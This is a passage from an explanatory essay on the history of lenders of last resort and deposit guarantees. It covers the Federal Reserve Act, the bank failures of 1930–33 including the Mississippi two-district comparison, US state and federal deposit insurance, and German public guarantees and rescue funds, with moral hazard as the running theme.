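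Member banks supplied the Reserve Banks' capital. Each member subscribed 6 per cent of its own capital and surplus (mostly accumulated profits), paid half at the start, and could have to pay the rest later. A bank with $500,000 would subscribe $30,000 and pay in $15,000. If the Reserve Bank could not meet its debts, that member could lose up to $60,000, twice its subscription, but it did not have to cover another member that failed to pay its share. In return, members received a dividend of at most 6 per cent a year on what they had paid in. Profits beyond that went to the Reserve Bank's own surplus and to the Treasury. The government also guaranteed the notes, so the public would bear any loss that the collateral, the gold and the members could not cover.

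This changed who examined the banks. Members of a clearing house had examined one another because each might have to cover a rival's debts in proportion to its own size. The Act capped a member's loss and gave the job of examination to officials. Government examiners visited every member at least twice a year. A Reserve Bank could order a further examination, at the member's expense, to find out how much credit the member was giving and to whom. Examiners could not normally reveal the names of a bank's borrowers to anyone outside the bank. A bank that broke the rules could lose its membership or its charter, and directors who had agreed to the breach were personally liable for the damage. A member whose reserve fell below the legal minimum could not make new loans or pay dividends until it restored the reserve.

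The framers worried about one form of moral hazard, speculation. Most people who bought shares used borrowed money, and Miron reports a widespread concern that central bank lending meant for business would feed the stock market instead. Because of this concern, Section 13 excluded debts incurred for "carrying or trading in stocks". The framers treated the other form, in which a bank keeps less cash because it knows it can borrow, mainly as a benefit. John Rich, the first reserve agent in Minneapolis, praised the Act in January 1915 for "the mobilization of banking reserves", and Section 19 lowered the reserves that banks had to keep. Forty years earlier in London, Hankey had attacked this reliance on borrowing.

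### What the Act left out

National banks had to join, but membership was optional for state banks and trust companies. Those that wanted to join had to meet the national standards for capital and reserves, which were often stricter than their own states', and few joined at first. The United States had about 7,000 national banks in 1910. Parthemos, in *The Federal Reserve Act of 1913*, puts the number of banking institutions on the eve of the Federal Reserve at more than 25,000, and finds that those without a national charter held over half of all deposits. A member could not obtain a Reserve Bank loan on a non-member's behalf without the Board's permission. The New York trusts, which the Clearing House had not protected in 1907, could therefore remain outside the Federal Reserve's protection as well.

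The Act also gave the Reserve Banks no instructions for a panic. Bordo and Wheelock explain that neither Aldrich nor the drafters of the final Act provided any, because they believed their reforms would prevent panics. H. Parker Willis, who had advised the House banking committee, wrote in 1915 that there would be "no necessity of emergency measures". The Cleveland Fed's *The Federal Reserve System and World War I* calls it curious that an act prompted by banking crises contains so little about them.

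The Act left important decisions to the officials in charge. It did not require a Reserve Bank to lend freely when depositors panicked, so the directors of each of the twelve Reserve Banks could decide differently. If five of its members agreed, the Board could force one Reserve Bank to lend to another, which would move cash to a district that had run short. It could not make a Reserve Bank lend to a bank that had no eligible paper. Section 13(3), the emergency power to lend to borrowers other than banks, came later.

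Congress also left in place the thousands of small banks with a single office. Each lent mostly to one town or one kind of farming, so a bad harvest could ruin it. Bordo and Wheelock think leaving this system in place may have mattered at least as much as the faults in the lending rules, since Canada and Britain had a few large banks with branches across the country.

The Act's most explicit emergency measure was temporary. Section 27 extended the Aldrich-Vreeland currency to June 1915 and lowered the tax on it, which now started at 3 per cent and rose to 6. Banks issued their emergency notes in 1914 on these terms.

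### Interest rates and panics after 1914

Interest rates rose less steeply each autumn after 1914. Miron measures the average seasonal swing in the rate on three-month loans at over 1.6 percentage points between 1890 and 1914, and under 0.4 between then and 1940. The timing of the Reserve Banks' lending suggests that they helped cause this change. Carlson and Wheelock find that lending peaked in December in the Northeast and Chicago, where shoppers and firms settling their accounts wanted cash at the end of the year, and mostly in the autumn in farming districts.

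Miron (1986), in *Financial Panics, the Seasonality of the Nominal Interest Rate*, goes further and concludes that removing the seasonal swing made panics less frequent. A plausible mechanism is that before 1914, banks' reserves were lowest relative to their deposits when harvest demand was highest, so a loss they could have absorbed in July might have made them fail in October.

The first difficulty is that the war began just before the Reserve Banks opened. *Can a Lender of Last Resort Stabilize Financial Markets* cites Wohar and Fishe's objection that the war and the closing of New York's financial markets also changed how interest rates behaved, and that these causes are hard to separate. Seasonal swings shrank in many other countries at about the same time.

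It is also doubtful that panics became less frequent. Miron took his count of earlier panics from a list Kemmerer published in 1910, which included 29 panics between 1873 and 1908. Kemmerer admitted that he had found the minor ones in "a rather hasty perusal" of a financial newspaper. Jalil (2015), in *A New History of Banking Panics in the United States, 1825–1929*, searched financial newspapers again using a fixed rule, counting an episode only if at least three banks were involved in connected runs and suspensions of payment. Only eight of Kemmerer's 29 panics met this rule.

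Jalil's list has eleven panics from 1873 to 1914, about one every four years, and five from 1915 to 1929, one every three years. The later five were all local, in Boston, North Dakota, Florida and Georgia. The lack of a nationwide panic in those 15 years is only weak evidence that the Federal Reserve succeeded, because there had been just three nationwide panics in the previous 42 years. At that rate, a 15-year gap would occur by chance roughly one time in three.

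The founders may have been partly right to link panics to the seasons. Five of the seven major panics that Jalil finds since 1825 began between August and November. Calomiris and Gorton, whose work Carlson and Wheelock summarise, reject the founders' theory and argue that depositors ran when bad economic news made them doubt banks in general. Both explanations could be true if bad news did more damage in the autumn. A steadier supply of cash would then make some panics less likely without removing their main cause.

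Congress had few such doubts. The Act had given the Reserve Banks charters for only 20 years, and in 1927 Congress made them permanent.

### Banks with less cash

By then banks had changed what they held. Carlson and Wheelock compare the balance sheets of national banks in 1894–1914 with those in 1921–28, leaving out the war years and the phase-in of the new reserve rules.

| Share of total assets | 1894–1914 | 1921–28 |
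| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash in the vault, all national banks | 5 to 20% | 2.5% or less |
| Country banks' deposits at other national banks | 12.6% | 5.7% |
| Reserve-city banks' deposits at other national banks | 15.6% | 4.3% |
| Reserves above the legal minimum, country banks | 11% | 9% |
| Reserves above the legal minimum, reserve-city banks | 12% | 8% |
| Reserves above the legal minimum, banks in New York, Chicago and St Louis | 8% | 6% |

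The first three rows show the largest falls, but Congress intended most of that change. The Act cut a country bank's required reserve from 15 per cent of its deposits to 12 per cent of those payable within 30 days and 5 per cent of the rest. A New York bank's requirement fell from 25 per cent to 18 and 5. Congress also wanted to break up the pyramid of reserves in New York, so after three years banks could no longer count deposits at city banks towards their reserves. An amendment in 1917 lowered the requirements again and stopped counting vault cash towards them, so banks had less reason to hold it. The Reserve Banks' faster cheque clearing probably contributed to the falls too.

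The last three rows better show what banks chose to do because they exclude the reserves required by law. As a share of assets, the remaining reserves fell by two to four percentage points. Banks evidently felt more comfortable holding less, but they kept at least two-thirds of the earlier share.

Whether this was moral hazard depends on who bore the risk. A bank that keeps less cash and rediscounts good notes every October pays interest on the loan and remains liable for the notes, so the Reserve Bank takes on little risk. The country gains the saving that reformers wanted, because a pooled reserve can serve districts that need cash at different times. The arrangement would become moral hazard if banks used the freed money to take risks they would have avoided without the Federal Reserve's backing.

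The figures on that question are mixed. Loans stayed at about 50 to 60 per cent of national banks' assets. Securities rose from around 15 per cent to over 20, and US government bonds account for only about two points of the increase, so banks did buy more private securities. Country banks' capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first, fell from 20 per cent of assets in 1914 to 15 per cent in 1921. But it had already fallen from over 35 per cent in 1896, long before banks could borrow from a Reserve Bank.

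Carlson and Wheelock did not test whether the Federal Reserve caused any of these changes. The natural test would be to compare member banks with the state banks that did not join, but consistent figures for state banks do not exist. They nevertheless conclude that a lender of last resort encouraged banks to behave in ways that made them more likely to need one. The cash figures support at least a milder version of that claim, that banks took a saving Congress had offered them. The saving was safe only if the Reserve Banks lent in a panic, and many of them did not do so in the early 1930s.

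## The bank failures of 1930 to 1933

Roughly 9,000 American banks failed in the Great Depression, the largest wave of failures in the country's history according to *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026). Panics broke out in late 1930, twice in 1931 and again in early 1933. The Reserve Banks had been open for sixteen years when the first panic began.

They had also just shown that they could contain a crisis. When the stock market crashed in October 1929, the New York Reserve Bank lent heavily to the city's banks so they could take over loans to stockbrokers. It also bought more than $100 million of government securities, and depositors did not panic. The Federal Reserve Board in Washington approved these steps afterwards, but many of its members were annoyed that New York had acted on its own.

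### Why so little help reached the banks

Most of the banks that failed in late 1930 were small and did not belong to the Federal Reserve. In 1923, about 19,300 banks were nonmembers, and they held $10.6 billion of deposits, compared with the members' $27.1 billion. Bordo and Wheelock see their exclusion from Fed lending as one of the Act's main flaws. The Board rarely made exceptions, though it let the Atlanta Reserve Bank lend to nonmembers in 1929 to stop a local panic in Florida. Officials felt no particular responsibility for banks that had chosen not to join, much as the New York Clearing House had felt none for the trusts in 1907.

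Many member banks had little paper that a Reserve Bank would accept. Banks nationwide owned far more eligible paper than they ever pledged, but the amount varied greatly with a bank's size and district, and a bank that ran short could not borrow against another's surplus.

Banks with good collateral were often afraid to borrow against it. A bank that borrows in a panic may look weak to its depositors and so bring on the run it fears. Economists call this problem stigma. In the 1920s the Reserve Banks had discouraged members from staying in debt, and in February 1929 the Board told them to crack down on members that borrowed while making speculative loans. Once the panics began, depositors studied balance sheets to work out which bank would fail next, whereas the old clearing houses had kept such figures secret during a panic.

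The Reserve Banks could provide cash without stigma by buying bills that a bank had guaranteed, since the seller did not have to ask for a loan. In the autumn of 1931, their purchases raised their holdings from $218 million to $769 million in five weeks. By then they owned about 80 per cent of all such bills in the country. Hardly any banks outside New York had bills to sell, so the market that Warburg had hoped to build was too small to help most of the banks in trouble.

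Banks' reluctance to borrow also misled Federal Reserve officials. Benjamin Strong, who ran the New York Reserve Bank until 1928, treated low borrowing by the city's banks as a sign that money was plentiful, and considered $50 million or less comfortable. In January 1930 the head of the Minneapolis Reserve Bank complained that money was getting "almost 'sloppy'". By July the New York City banks owed the Reserve Bank nothing, and loans to all member banks had fallen from $500 million in January to $226 million. But low borrowing could also mean that banks were too frightened to borrow or had nothing to pledge.

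The Reserve Banks also disagreed with one another and with the Board. New York asked several times in early 1930 to cut its lending rate and buy more securities, and the Board refused. In March 1933, when New York's gold was about to fall below the legal minimum, Chicago refused to supply gold in exchange for government securities until the Board forced it to lend. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, whose *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963) is the classic criticism of the Federal Reserve in these years, blame such quarrels on the lack of a forceful leader after Strong's death. But officials were misreading Strong's own gauge, so it is less certain that he would have acted differently.

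Gold became a serious constraint only in 1931. Britain left the gold standard that September, and people who expected the United States to follow took gold and currency out of American banks. The Reserve Banks raised their rates, believing they were following Bagehot. In five weeks their loans and bill purchases grew by nearly $1 billion, but withdrawals were even larger, and member banks' reserves fell by $142 million.

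The Reserve Banks could have made up the difference by buying government bonds, but under the law this could increase the amount of gold they needed. Each $100 of Federal Reserve notes had to be backed by at least $40 of gold, and the other $60 by gold or eligible paper, such as merchants' debts. Suppose a Reserve Bank has issued $100 million of notes and holds $60 million of merchants' debts, so it needs $40 million of gold. It buys $20 million of bonds, and the banks that receive the money use it to repay their loans. The Reserve Bank now holds only $40 million of merchants' debts and needs $60 million of gold, even though it has issued no more notes.

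Later researchers, including Friedman and Schwartz, concluded that the Federal Reserve had enough gold to buy bonds on a large scale despite the gold requirement. The Board could also have suspended the requirement, as it eventually did in March 1933. In late 1930 gold was flowing into the country, so a shortage of it can't explain why most Reserve Banks did so little in the first panic.

### Were the failed banks solvent?

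Friedman and Schwartz argued that runs brought down many banks that were illiquid but solvent, and that the Federal Reserve could have saved them by lending. Peter Temin and other economists replied that banks failed because incomes and asset prices were falling and borrowers could not repay. On this view, more lending would mostly have delayed the failures and left the Reserve Banks with some of the losses.

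Accounts of the Bank of United States, a New York member bank that failed in December 1930, differ sharply. Friedman called it a "perfectly good bank". A rescue merger fell through because neither the New York Reserve Bank nor the clearing house banks would guarantee $20 million of its assets. Later historians found that the bank had expanded rapidly, lent heavily on property as prices fell, lent to its own insiders and used fraud to hide its weaknesses. Examiners had known of these problems well before it failed. Bagehot's rule would not have required anyone to guarantee such assets, so this failure is a poor example of the Federal Reserve's negligence.

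Most research on individual banks also favours the insolvency view. Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason studied the Chicago panic of June 1932 and found that depositors ran on solvent and insolvent banks alike, but only the insolvent ones failed as a result. In a later paper covering the whole Depression, they found that most failed banks had visibly weak balance sheets beforehand. That doesn't quite settle whether insolvency caused the failures, because a weak bank can still be solvent, and depositors are more likely to run on a weak bank than a strong one.

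The amount recovered from a failed bank's assets is a more direct guide to whether the bank had been solvent. From 1865 to 1934, the receivers of failed national banks collected an average of 75 cents for each dollar that the banks owed, and 72 cents where large withdrawals had come just before the failure. Judging solvency from these recoveries requires an assumption about how much of the assets' value the failure itself destroyed. If it destroyed none, only banks whose receivers collected the full dollar had been solvent. If it destroyed a fifth, banks whose receivers collected at least 80 cents had been solvent. Correia and colleagues calculate that runs on solvent banks account for 8 per cent of failures on the first assumption and 22 per cent on the second.

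These figures come from seven decades of national banks, whereas most of the banks that failed in the Depression had state charters. At the Depression's worst, more banks failed than their earlier condition would have predicted, and failing banks lost more of their deposits than in earlier crises. When thousands of banks are selling assets at once, a receiver may collect little because of the panic rather than because the loans were always bad. None of this evidence can show directly what would have happened if someone had lent to the banks.

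### One state, two Reserve Banks

The border between two Reserve districts ran across the middle of Mississippi, and the two Reserve Banks had opposite policies. Richardson and Troost (2009), in *Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression*, used this as a natural experiment. In July 1929 the southern half of the state, in the Atlanta district, had 141 banks, and the northern half, in the St Louis district, had 169. Both halves grew cotton and had the same banking laws and state examiners.

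The Atlanta Fed followed Bagehot's rule. In each of four local panics before the Depression, it had rushed cash to the area and lent quickly. The St Louis Fed believed in the real bills doctrine, so it thought credit should shrink in a slump. It often asked a borrower for government bonds on top of the merchants' debts the law required, so a bank had to hand over $2 of its best assets to get $1 of cash. It dropped this policy in July 1931.

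On 7 November 1930 Caldwell and Company, which controlled the largest financial group in the South, collapsed in Nashville. Over the next three weeks the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's loans to its members rose by $2.8 million, while the St Louis Reserve Bank's fell by $2.1 million. Mississippi stayed calm until 19 December, when the state closed three banks. The next day a larger bank placed itself under state control after its president died in suspicious circumstances. Runs spread across Mississippi within a week, and 49 banks closed. Only about one Mississippi bank in eight was a Federal Reserve member, so help had to reach the others through the city banks that lent to them.

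The table gives the percentage of banks that suspended (closed for at least a day) and the percentage that were liquidated and never reopened.

| July to June | Suspended, Atlanta half | Suspended, St Louis half | Liquidated, Atlanta half | Liquidated, St Louis half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1929–30 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| 1930–31 | 14.2 | 39.5 | 7.1 | 18.6 |
| 1931–32 | 14.9 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
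| 1932–33 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| Share of July 1929 banks, whole period | 38.7 | 59.2 | 26.8 | 34.4 |

Banks in the St Louis half did much worse than those in the Atlanta half in the year of the panic, when the policies differed, and about the same after St Louis changed its policy. Over the four years, 73 per cent of the banks in the Atlanta half escaped liquidation, compared with 66 per cent in the St Louis half. Atlanta's lending doesn't seem to have merely postponed failures, since the Atlanta half also had slightly fewer liquidations in each of the next two years.

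Richardson and Troost then added each bank's Reserve district to the statistical model that Calomiris and Mason had used to argue that insolvency caused the failures. A bank's financial condition still predicted how long it would last, but so did its district. In the simplest version, which leaves out the condition of individual banks, the panic raised an average bank's cumulative risk of failing or suspending by about 36 percentage points, and Atlanta's policy lowered it by about 30. In versions that account for differences between banks and counties, the estimated reduction from Atlanta's policy ranges from 28 to 37 points.

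An unnoticed local shock could explain the gap only if it hit the northern half for about ten weeks, stopped at the district border and left no trace before or after. Richardson and Troost searched newspapers and official reports for such a shock and found none. The gap remains when they compare only banks within 50 miles of the border. No Mississippi bank had financial links to Caldwell, and no bank in either half received a subsidy or a bailout during the panic. Samples of bank officers and figures on deposits also show no sign that better bankers moved south to be near a more generous lender.

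Examiners' reports on the suspended banks are probably the best evidence on solvency. During the panic, 37 of the 67 suspended banks in the St Louis half had good assets, compared with 3 of the 12 in the Atlanta half. So most of the banks that closed under St Louis, the stricter lender, were apparently illiquid rather than insolvent, while the few that closed under Atlanta, the more generous one, were mostly in serious financial trouble. Bagehot's rule should produce this pattern.

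The banks repaid their emergency loans from the Atlanta Reserve Bank, which made a profit on them. Businesses in Atlanta's half of the state also did better than those in the St Louis half. The number of wholesale firms fell by 18 per cent in Atlanta's half between 1929 and 1933, compared with 35 per cent in the St Louis half, though some of that difference may have had other causes.

The comparison is also a rough test of moral hazard, because Atlanta's banks had been able to watch their Reserve Bank end four panics. In 1929 banks in the Atlanta half were as liquid as those in the north, with liquid assets making up 38 per cent of the average bank's total in both halves. But the Atlanta banks' owners had less at stake, with capital averaging 11 per cent of assets against 13 per cent in the north. This difference is consistent with moral hazard, but it is small and has many possible causes.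 Richardson and Troost also doubt that the public knew how the two policies differed. Until March 1930 Mississippi guaranteed deposits throughout the state, which could have encouraged carelessness in both halves and hidden any effect of Atlanta's policy.

The study's main weakness is that it covers one farming state in one panic. *Monetary Intervention Really Did Mitigate Banking Panics During the Great Depression* (Jalil, 2012) extended the comparison to eleven stretches of the Atlanta district's border. By the end of 1930, suspension rates on Atlanta's side were on average 11.8 percentage points lower than across the border, but the results varied considerably by location. Atlanta's side did better in nine of the eleven comparisons in 1929 but in only six in 1930. Three of the five exceptions in 1930 were in Tennessee, where Caldwell had collapsed. If emergency lending was the cause, it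 is harder to explain why the advantage was more widespread in 1929, before the panic. Mississippi remains the more convincing case because the gap there appeared when the policies differed in a panic and disappeared when they converged.

The evidence supports a narrower version of Friedman and Schwartz's charge. Prompt lending would probably have saved many banks in the first panic, at little cost. It would have helped less with the later failures, which were due more to bad loans and falling prices.

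### The Banking Act of 1932

By January 1932 the heads of the Federal Reserve Board and the New York Reserve Bank had decided that the law needed changing. Carter Glass, by then a senator, at first opposed them because he still believed in the real bills doctrine. *Banking Act of 1932*, by Gou, Richardson and colleagues, quotes President Herbert Hoover's complaint that this opposition was like withholding treatment from a dying patient "for fear if he got well he might do something foolish".

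The Act, passed in February, let a Reserve Bank lend to a member bank against any assets the Reserve Bank found satisfactory, but only if the member bank had no more than $5 million of capital, the circumstances were exceptional, and five members of the Board agreed. The borrower paid at least one percentage point above the normal rate, according to Bordo and Wheelock, though Gou and colleagues give half a point. Groups of five or more member banks could also borrow together.

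The Act also let government bonds back Federal Reserve notes, which removed the difficulty over gold. Under pressure from Congress, the Reserve Banks then bought about $1 billion of bonds in a few months. Prices stopped falling that summer and industrial production began to recover. But the Reserve Banks stopped buying once their loans to member banks had fallen back to the level of the previous summer, which they usually took as a sign that money was easy again.

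The last and worst panic began in February 1933. The Board asked for a national bank holiday, and President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country soon after taking office in March. Congress then removed the limit on the size of banks that could borrow and the requirement that five Board members agree, and for one year it let Reserve Banks lend to non-member banks. In 1935 it made the broader collateral rules permanent and gave the Board more control over the Reserve Banks. By then it had also created federal deposit insurance and, in Section 13(3), let the Reserve Banks lend beyond the banking system.

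By early 1933, the law allowed the Reserve Banks to lend against far more assets than in 1930. That was little use to the thousands of banks outside the System or to members afraid to be seen borrowing, and it did not require any official to act. Under the earlier, narrower law, the Atlanta Reserve Bank had managed because its officials wanted to lend and found ways to get cash to nonmember banks, while the St Louis Reserve Bank was asking for twice the collateral.

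## Deposit guarantees and bank risk-taking in the United States and Germany

After the bank failures of the early 1930s, Congress guaranteed deposits. A guarantee is a promise to a bank's creditors that someone will pay them if the bank cannot, whereas an emergency loan from a Reserve Bank goes to the bank itself, which is expected to repay it.

A deposit guarantee is always in force, and insured depositors have little reason to ask what the bank does with their money. An emergency loan usually lasts for weeks or months, and the lender can refuse it. The bank's other creditors also still have reason to worry, because the central bank takes good assets as collateral, and if the bank fails anyway, those creditors share what is left. This difference shrinks if everyone expects the central bank to lend to any bank in trouble, since creditors can then count on being repaid in full. Evidence on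 guarantees therefore probably overstates the moral hazard that a strict lender of last resort would cause, and is a better guide to a lax one.

Even for guarantees, the effect on risk-taking is hard to measure. Governments often introduce them when banks are already in trouble, so insured banks may look reckless because of that trouble rather than the insurance. The best studies avoid this problem by comparing guaranteed banks with similar banks nearby that had no guarantee, or by following banks that lost their guarantee for reasons unrelated to a crisis.

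### The state funds of 1908

Between 1907 and 1917, eight states passed laws to insure deposits at state-chartered banks. Six were farm states stretching from North Dakota south to Texas. Oklahoma's fund opened first, in 1908. Competing banks jointly backed any member in trouble through a shared fund, with no guarantee from the state. Members paid a small yearly charge based on their deposits and could face a further, capped charge in an emergency. Small rural banks campaigned for the laws, while large city banks fought them because they did not want to pay for other banks' risky farm loans.

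The Supreme Court ruled that national banks could not join state deposit insurance schemes, so insured and uninsured banks competed for the same depositors. Calomiris and Jaremski (2016) used this in *Stealing Deposits* to measure the effect of insurance. They compared the change at insured banks with the change at national banks in the same state, which removes the effect of statewide events such as a good harvest. They then subtracted the difference between state and national banks in neighbouring states without insurance, in case state banks were pulling ahead everywhere. Their data cover 9,027 state banks and 1,925 national banks every two years from 1900 to 1920. The insured banks were in Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota.

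| | Effect of insurance on insured banks | Same estimate, war years left out | Change at national banks in insured states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deposits | +30.8% | +20.4% | −13.8% |
| Loans | +24.9% | +15.7% | −6.5% |
| Cash as a share of assets | −3.5 points | −0.4 points | +4.2 points |
| Capital as a share of assets | −2.6 points | −2.2 points | +2.1 points |

The first column measures the gap between insured and uninsured banks, and part of that gap comes from changes at the uninsured banks. An insured bank's deposits rose by about 15.6 per cent, or $10,559, on average, while a national bank in the same state lost $23,248. There were nearly three state banks for every national bank, so most of the money the insured banks gained probably came from their uninsured rivals. Similarly, the figures for cash and capital partly reflect national banks becoming more cautious, so they don't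 mean that insured banks' own ratios fell by that much.

Insurance seems to have worked by making depositors less watchful. At uninsured state banks, deposits tended to grow more slowly or leave if the bank had little capital, had lent out most of its assets or owned a lot of foreclosed property, but these warning signs had almost no effect on deposits at insured banks. The timing also suggests that insurance caused the state banks' gains. Nebraska and South Dakota passed insurance laws in 1909 that did not take effect, and state banks there made no unusual gains until working insurance funds opened in 1911 and 1916.

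The effect of deposit insurance depended heavily on banks' opportunities to gamble. Crop prices nearly doubled between 1914 and 1919, and insured banks grew most in the counties whose crops had gained most. Once Calomiris and Jaremski allow for this, the effect on deposits elsewhere falls from 30.8 per cent to 10.9 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Data ending in 1913 would show that insurance had hardly changed how much cash banks held.

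Prices collapsed after 1920. Every guarantee fund stopped operating during the decade, and depositors avoided losses only in Texas. As claims mounted, the funds issued promises to pay from future charges on member banks, and the sounder banks avoided those charges by switching to national charters.

Not every study links the extra risk to insurance. Calomiris and Jaremski report that Felipe Aldunate (2015), comparing three pairs of neighbouring states, found faster deposit growth at insured banks but no extra risk-taking or failures. Aldunate looked at only one year before each fund opened and one year after, whereas the larger study finds effects that grew over time, so the short window may explain the difference. Ching-Yi Chung and Gary Richardson (2006) found no link between insurance and the number of banks that closed when the funds collapsed, but they did find that closures caused by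 mismanagement rose unusually before the collapses.

### Federal insurance and the savings and loan crisis

The Banking Act of 1933 created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), at first as a temporary measure. It could pay a depositor no more than $2,500, or about $46,000 in 2016 money. By 2016, the limit had reached $250,000 per account. According to a brief by Calomiris and Jaremski (2017), also called *Stealing Deposits*, the FDIC by then guaranteed about $7 trillion of deposits with a fund of $75 billion, just over 1 per cent. Depositors could trust such a small fund because, unlike the state schemes, it had taxpayers behind it.

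For several decades the insurance seemed to do no harm. From the mid-1940s to the mid-1970s only a handful of insured banks failed in a typical year, although every bank paid the same rate for its insurance however much risk it took. This is evidence against the view that guarantees always lead to recklessness. One explanation is that regulators limited new banks and capped the interest that banks could pay depositors, which made bank charters valuable and gave their owners much to lose. Keeley's 1990 study supports this, since it found that banks with more valuable charters held more capital and paid lower interest on uninsured borrowing. The state funds suggest another possibility, that banks in those decades had few opportunities to take large risks.

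Savings and loan associations, which had their own federal insurance fund, then showed what could happen when owners had nothing to lose. They took short-term deposits and made mortgages at rates fixed for up to thirty years. An association that earned 7 per cent on its old mortgages and paid depositors 11 per cent lost $4 a year on every $100. After interest rates soared at the end of the 1970s, many associations owed more than their mortgages would have sold for.

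A hypothetical example shows why an association's owners might then gamble. The association owes depositors 100 and has assets worth 100, so the owners' stake is zero. It can invest in a property venture that is equally likely to gain 14 or lose 26, so on average the venture loses 6.

| Owners' stake | Owners expect if they do nothing | Owners expect from the venture | Insurer's expected loss on the venture |
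| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| 15 | 15 | 14.5 | 5.5 |

Owners with nothing at stake take the venture because the insurer bears the whole loss if it fails, while owners with 15 at stake turn it down. In this example, owners start to gamble once their stake falls below 14, without any change in their character.

Regulators did not close the insolvent associations early because the insurance fund did not have enough money to pay all the depositors. Instead, they lowered the capital requirement and allowed accounting methods that made the associations look healthier. In 1980 Congress raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 and gave the associations more freedom to invest outside home mortgages. Brokers could split a large sum into fully insured deposits and send them to the associations that paid the most interest, so a failing association could grow very fast.

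Between 1986 and 1995, 1,043 savings and loan associations failed. Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut of the FDIC put the total cost at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion. Moral hazard caused only part of this. High interest rates had already produced large losses before the associations began taking greater risks, some managers committed fraud, and Texas property prices fell sharply when oil prices dropped. But keeping insolvent associations open gave them years to add to the losses.

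Distinguishing institutions that gambled from those that were only unlucky requires a comparison within the industry. Calomiris and Jaremski single out a 1995 study by Elijah Brewer that compared savings and loan associations that had suffered large losses with those that had not. They count it among the studies that find serious moral hazard.

### Germany removes a guarantee

Germany's savings banks, which then numbered about 450, belong to local governments and do not compete with one another. Until 2001, governments guaranteed their debts, and a savings bank could not technically become insolvent. Commercial banks complained that this was unfair. After a lawsuit at the European Court of Justice, the European Union ordered Germany in July 2001 to end the guarantees. Because no banking crisis prompted the change, the episode is unusually useful for measuring moral hazard.

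Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, studied the savings banks' business customers from 1996 to 2006. They scored the safety of 87,702 firms using profits, sales, net worth and similar figures from the firms' financial accounts. This let them assess how safe the banks' borrowers were without relying on the banks' own ratings, which the banks might have revised once the guarantees ended.

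After the guarantees ended, the average borrower's safety score rose by 7.7 per cent and the average loan shrank by 17.5 per cent, according to Gropp and colleagues' 2012 draft. The remaining customers also paid 0.88 percentage points more interest, even though they were safer. The 2010 draft has nearly the same figures for safety and loan size, but interest rose by only 0.46 points, so the interest estimate evidently depends on the researchers' method.

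The savings banks became choosier as Germany entered a recession, when the average applicant was probably becoming riskier. Borrowers' average score rose most, by 0.29, at the savings banks that had lent to the riskiest customers, compared with 0.08 at the safer ones. A comparison group of 877 other German banks, which had never had these guarantees, became riskier over the same years.

Gropp and colleagues think creditors forced the change by demanding more interest from riskier banks, but their evidence for this is weaker. In the weeks around the decision, the extra interest that investors required on savings banks' bonds, compared with German government debt, rose from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points, while the spread on other banks' bonds hardly changed. Even this small rise is odd, because bonds issued before the decision kept their guarantee.

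Other researchers reach the opposite conclusion. In *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, Körner and Schnabel (2013) find that the savings banks took more risk after 2001. They argue that the savings banks' costs rose because these banks depended on the Landesbanken, large regional banks that had lost the same guarantees. Higher costs reduced the value of a savings bank's future profits, so its owners had less to lose. *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (2014) finds the same pattern at the Landesbanken, which lent to riskier borrowers after 2001, especially the Landesbanken whose future profits were likely to lose the most value. They also took on more exposure to the global market in short-term debt backed by pools of loans, which seized up in 2007.

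The Landesbanken are easier to explain than the savings banks. They could issue guaranteed bonds until 2005, so for four years they could borrow cheaply despite poor prospects, much like the failing savings and loan associations. Announcing the end of a guarantee years ahead can therefore increase risk-taking for a time. The two studies of the savings banks disagree about the same firms. Gropp and colleagues' customer accounts show lending more directly than the data in most banking studies, but the dispute makes it unsafe to treat their 7.7 per cent as the general effect of a guarantee.

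### Rescues by rival banks

German banks also belong to associations whose rescue funds can inject capital into a troubled member. Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, asked whether banks that expected such a rescue took more risk. These rescues resemble a shared fund for AI labs more than deposit insurance does, because the money keeps the firm itself in business and comes from a fund that its competitors support.

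Dam and Koetter tested whether banks with a higher chance of being rescued got into trouble more often. They could not simply compare rescued banks with others, because every rescued bank was by definition in trouble. Instead, they used factors that changed a bank's chance of rescue but, they assumed, did not otherwise affect how much risk it took. For instance, rescues were less common around state elections and more common in states that had often rescued banks before. From these patterns, they estimated the chance of rescue that each of 3,517 banks could expect between 1995 and 2006.

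Moving from a low expectation of rescue to a high one raised a bank's yearly probability of distress from 6.6 to 9.4 per cent, or by about two-fifths. Dam and Koetter's 2011 draft reports a somewhat larger increase, from 6.2 to 9.9 per cent. In that draft, "low" means a 38 per cent chance of rescue and "high" means an 89 per cent chance.

The official measure of distress includes the rescues themselves, so an association that is quick to inject capital may record more distress even if its members are no riskier. Dam and Koetter partly address this weakness with other measures. Banks that expected a rescue also had more bad loans and more exposure to changes in interest rates, though their core capital was no lower. The effect was larger when the draft excluded savings banks, so political control of those banks does not explain it. Most of the remaining banks were cooperatives, owned by their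 depositors.

Paying for rescues out of a common fund did not stop members from taking advantage of it. In the savings and cooperative sectors, the associations audited their members and rescued banks had to open their books to the fund, but these checks were not enough to eliminate the problem.

### Can an emergency loan avoid the problem?

Apart from the Mississippi comparison, few natural experiments on emergency lending are as clear as these, so the argument about it relies more on theory. *Liquidity, Risk Taking, and the Lender of Last Resort* (Repullo, 2005) models a bank that chooses how much cash to hold and how risky its loans are. A lender of last resort decides whether to help the bank after seeing a supervisor's information about those loans. If the lender charges no penalty rate, the bank holds less cash than it would without a lender, but its loans are no riskier. A penalty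 rate makes the bank choose riskier loans.

This looks like a direct challenge to Bagehot's high rate. The invented association shows how a high rate can encourage gambling. Its owners have 15 at stake, and they expect 15 if they do nothing and 14.5 if they choose the property venture. Suppose an emergency loan costs them an extra 2 in interest. Doing nothing is now worth 13, but the venture is worth 13.5, because the association can't pay the interest if the venture fails.

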